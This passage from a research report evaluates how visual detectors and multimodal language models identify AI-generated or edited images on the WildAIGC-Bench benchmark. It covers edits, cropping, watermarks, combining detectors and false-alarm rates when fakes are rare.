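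The photographs and the AI images show similar subjects. The largest category in both is public affairs and conflict. Most of the AI images accompanied misleading claims, but some came from openly disclosed advertising campaigns.

Besides the ten visual detectors, the test included fourteen multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images and that answer in words instead of giving a score. Six had special training in image forensics. The other eight were general-purpose models, which received a fixed prompt asking for a verdict of real or fake and a short reason.

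| Detector | Recall | Photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| Six forensic multimodal models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| Eight general multimodal models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
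| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

The general models found more fakes and raised fewer false alarms than the other two groups. FakeVLM had the highest recall of all 24 detectors, but only because it labelled so many images fake, including half of the photographs. Forensic training did not reliably help. B-Free, a visual detector, beat five of the six forensic multimodal models.

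These results probably understate what general models can do, because the models were tested with extended reasoning off or set low and could not look up where an image came from.

All ten visual detectors did worse on WildAIGC-Bench than on their average over the eight other benchmarks. PE-518's loss was entirely in recall, which fell from 92.7% to 22.8%, while it flagged even fewer photographs than on the other benchmarks. Its AUC also fell, from 98.6% to 56.6%, so the problem was not just another misplaced threshold.

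PE-518 scores 22.8% of the fakes higher than nearly all the photographs, but its AUC is only 56.6%. The remaining fakes must therefore outscore a randomly chosen photograph only about 44% of the time on average, which is slightly worse than chance. Lowering the threshold to catch more of them would flag real images at a faster rate than fakes.

B-Free had the highest AUC of the ten detectors, at 74.7%. If its scores for real and fake images followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 68%, hardly more than the 66.6% it achieved at a threshold of 0.5.

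This test did not include Guo and colleagues' prototype detector. The prototype also uses the Perception Encoder, but in a larger, frozen version, so PE-518's result doesn't show how the prototype would perform. High scores on WildRF and Chameleon offer little reassurance, though, because PE-518 reached 99.4% on WildRF and 90.9% on Chameleon.

### Local edits

A small edit can change what a photograph seems to prove while leaving most of the image unchanged. In one case from the benchmark, someone removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone. In others, edits added luxury logos to the clothes of Australian ministers and an apparently stuck bus to a flyover in Mumbai. Of the 24 detectors, 22 labelled the ministers' picture real, and 20 labelled the bus picture real.

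For 20 of the edits, the researchers also found the original photograph. A detector has to label the edit fake and the original real to get such a pair right:

| Detector | Both images right, out of 20 pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 |
| DDA | 5 |
| B-Free | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| PE-518 | 0 |

On 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors labelled both images real. None got the shopfront pair right.

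The visual detectors' scores are slightly more informative than their verdicts. B-Free scored the edit higher than its original in 13 of the 20 pairs, and DDA, DRCT and CO-SPY did so in 14. Guessing would give about ten, so with so few pairs this is weak evidence that the detectors respond to the edits at all. B-Free's result is particularly disappointing because its training set included photographs with one object replaced and the original background restored, much like these edits.

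Part of the problem may be that some detectors process only part of the image. DDA uses a 336-pixel square from the centre, and DRCT a 224-pixel square. Edits outside the square never reach the detector. PE-518 avoids this by shrinking the whole image, but then a small edit may cover only a few pixels. B-Free uses five crops, from the centre and the four corners, which still leave gaps in a large photograph.

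AI enhancement causes similar difficulties. One image in the benchmark came from low-resolution footage, to which an AI tool had added clear facial and clothing details that were not in the recording. All but one of the 24 detectors labelled the image real.

### Cropping, captions and watermarks

Images in circulation often arrive as screenshots, with a caption, account name or platform logo around the picture. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues kept both the file as they found it and a crop showing only the disputed picture. The main results above use the crops.

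Cropping raised average recall on the 126 images by 5.0 points for visual detectors and 4.6 points for forensic multimodal models, both trained for the task, but lowered it by 12.8 points for general models. AIDE gained the most, rising from 11.9% to 34.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most, falling from 61.9% to 34.1%.

Cropping helps a visual detector by removing unrelated material and making the picture larger in the input. To separate these effects, the researchers blurred everything outside the crop but kept the original size. PE-518 found 13 of the 126 fakes in the full files, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 in the crops, so both effects may contribute. The numbers are small, and blurring creates an artificial edge that could affect the score.

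The general models lost recall because the surroundings often contain useful evidence:

| What the crop removed | Images | Change in general models' recall |
|---|---|---|
| Generator mark or AI label only | 25 | −23.0 points |
| Text describing the claim only | 44 | −10.8 points |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 points |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 points |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 points |

A visible watermark can reveal that an image is generated, but a forger could remove it with basic editing software. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled a picture of a train fake, citing the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora, but accepted the same picture as plausible news footage once the watermark had been cropped out.

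Text, by contrast, can give a model a factual claim to check, and a model with general knowledge is better equipped for that than for judging pixels. One post showed cricketers celebrating, with a caption that placed them at the 2026 final. With the caption, GPT-5.6 Sol's response cast doubt on whether those players had appeared together at that match. Without it, the model labelled the pictures real and mentioned the natural lighting.

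The score on the files as found is fairer for a fact-checker, who normally has the whole post. Gemini 3.8 Flash's balanced accuracy on those files works out at 81.1%, two percentage points higher than on the crops. The score on the crops is fairer for an insurer who has only the photograph, without a caption.

### Knowledge of places and events

Some evidence remains after cropping because it comes from what the picture shows. Kimi K3 labelled the benchmark's fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, on the grounds that the sign had survived the January 2025 wildfires and that the letters and flames looked irregular. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same picture real because the firelight, smoke and terrain seemed consistent. In a fake picture of a flooded Disney World, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a mismatch between the buildings and the park's real layout.

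A visual detector cannot do this because it has no information about whether the sign burned, and a sufficiently good generator will leave few other clues in the image. This difference probably explains much of the general models' lead, though their written reasons don't prove how they reached a verdict.

Models lack such knowledge about events after their training, which is when false pictures spread fastest. The knowledge can also lead a model to doubt a genuine photograph of something that sounds impossible. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified both images correctly in only 12 of 24 pairs, each containing a fabrication and a genuine photograph of the same event.

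Many fakes depict things that a model could not know about. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), multimodal models classified artificial screenshots as genuine with high confidence, including a film page, a news site and a tea shop order. Their explanations cited the consistent layout, sharp text and lack of visible flaws, all of which current generators can produce.

### Combining different detectors

The detectors in WildAIGC-Bench often miss the same images. For 222 of the 600 fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors labelled the image real. For 96 fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors in each of the three groups did so.

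But the groups also make different mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten visual detectors missed, while B-Free found 79 that Gemini missed. Flagging every image that either Gemini or B-Free flags would catch 439 of the 600 fakes, or 73%. Together the two flagged at most 30 real photographs, so their combined balanced accuracy would be at least 84%, five points above Gemini alone.

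The partners were chosen after seeing the results, so this is a favourable case. Only 35 of the 80 pairings of a visual detector with a general model had higher balanced accuracy than the general model alone. The typical pairing raised recall by 9.4 percentage points, but it also raised the share of photographs wrongly flagged as generated by 9.0 points. Combining detectors helps mainly when both rarely raise false alarms.

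### Limits of the sample

WildAIGC-Bench can only include fakes that somebody has documented, and those that nobody has exposed may well be harder to detect. Fact-checkers also choose which images to investigate, and they have little reason to write about a fake that fools no one. The 27.6% recall of visual detectors is therefore not an estimate of their recall on all AI images online, most of which are not meant to deceive anyone.

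A few sources supplied many of the images. The fact-checking site Lead Stories supplied 131 of the 600 AI images, and two broadcasters, ABC in Australia and ABC News in the United States, supplied 378 of the 638 photographs. Giving every source page equal weight lowers Gemini 3.8 Flash's balanced accuracy from 79.2% to 76.6% and PE-518's from 60.6% to 58.0%, but Gemini remains first. Most of the photographs are credited press pictures, so false-positive rates could be quite different on phone snapshots.

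The general models may have an advantage that would not carry over to new cases. Fact-checks of these images were already online, so some of the models could have been trained on the images or the fact-checks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but the results do not show how large any advantage was.

Some of the labels could also be wrong. For certain images, the evidence includes a fact-checker's report that Google's tool had found an invisible SynthID watermark. In October 2026, the British fact-checker Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. A few wrong labels would hardly change the averages, but a positive watermark check is not conclusive.

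### Commercial detection services

The Full Fact investigation is also one of the few independent checks on a tool that the public uses. It shows that false alarms happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because Full Fact reported on five disputed images rather than a random sample.

Some studies test companies' paid detection services, though neither Ren and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues did. *SynCred-Bench* covers Sightengine, AI or Not and Hive. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses Winston.AI and Illuminarty alongside two research detectors to avoid relying on a single detector.

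Commercial detection services are harder to evaluate than public detectors. A company can change its model at any time, so a score applies only to the version tested. Outsiders usually can't check the training data, and a service trained on images from a public benchmark will score misleadingly high on it. A buyer would learn more from testing the service on recent images of the kind it will have to judge, including plenty of real ones.

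### What an alarm means when fakes are rare

About half of the images in WildAIGC-Bench are AI-made or edited, but in most collections the share is much smaller.

Suppose a news agency receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are AI-made, and runs B-Free on all of them. With the recall of 36.3% and false-positive rate of 3.13% from WildAIGC-Bench, B-Free would flag about 36 of the 100 fakes and 310 of the 9,900 photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash would do better, but most of its alarms would still be false:

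| | B-Free | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 36 | 60 |
| False alarms | 310 | 155 |
| Chance that a flagged image is AI-made | 10% | 28% |
| Fakes missed | 64 | 40 |
| Chance that an unflagged image is AI-made | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Before any test, an image from this collection had a 1% chance of being AI-made. If B-Free flags the image, that chance rises to 10%, which justifies a closer look but not accusing the sender. The chance falls only to 0.7% if B-Free doesn't flag it.

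If a fact-checker instead examined only suspicious images, and half of 10,000 such images were AI-made, B-Free would flag about 1,817 fakes and 157 photographs, so 92% of its flags would be correct. It would miss the other 3,183 fakes, and 40% of the images it did not flag would be fake.
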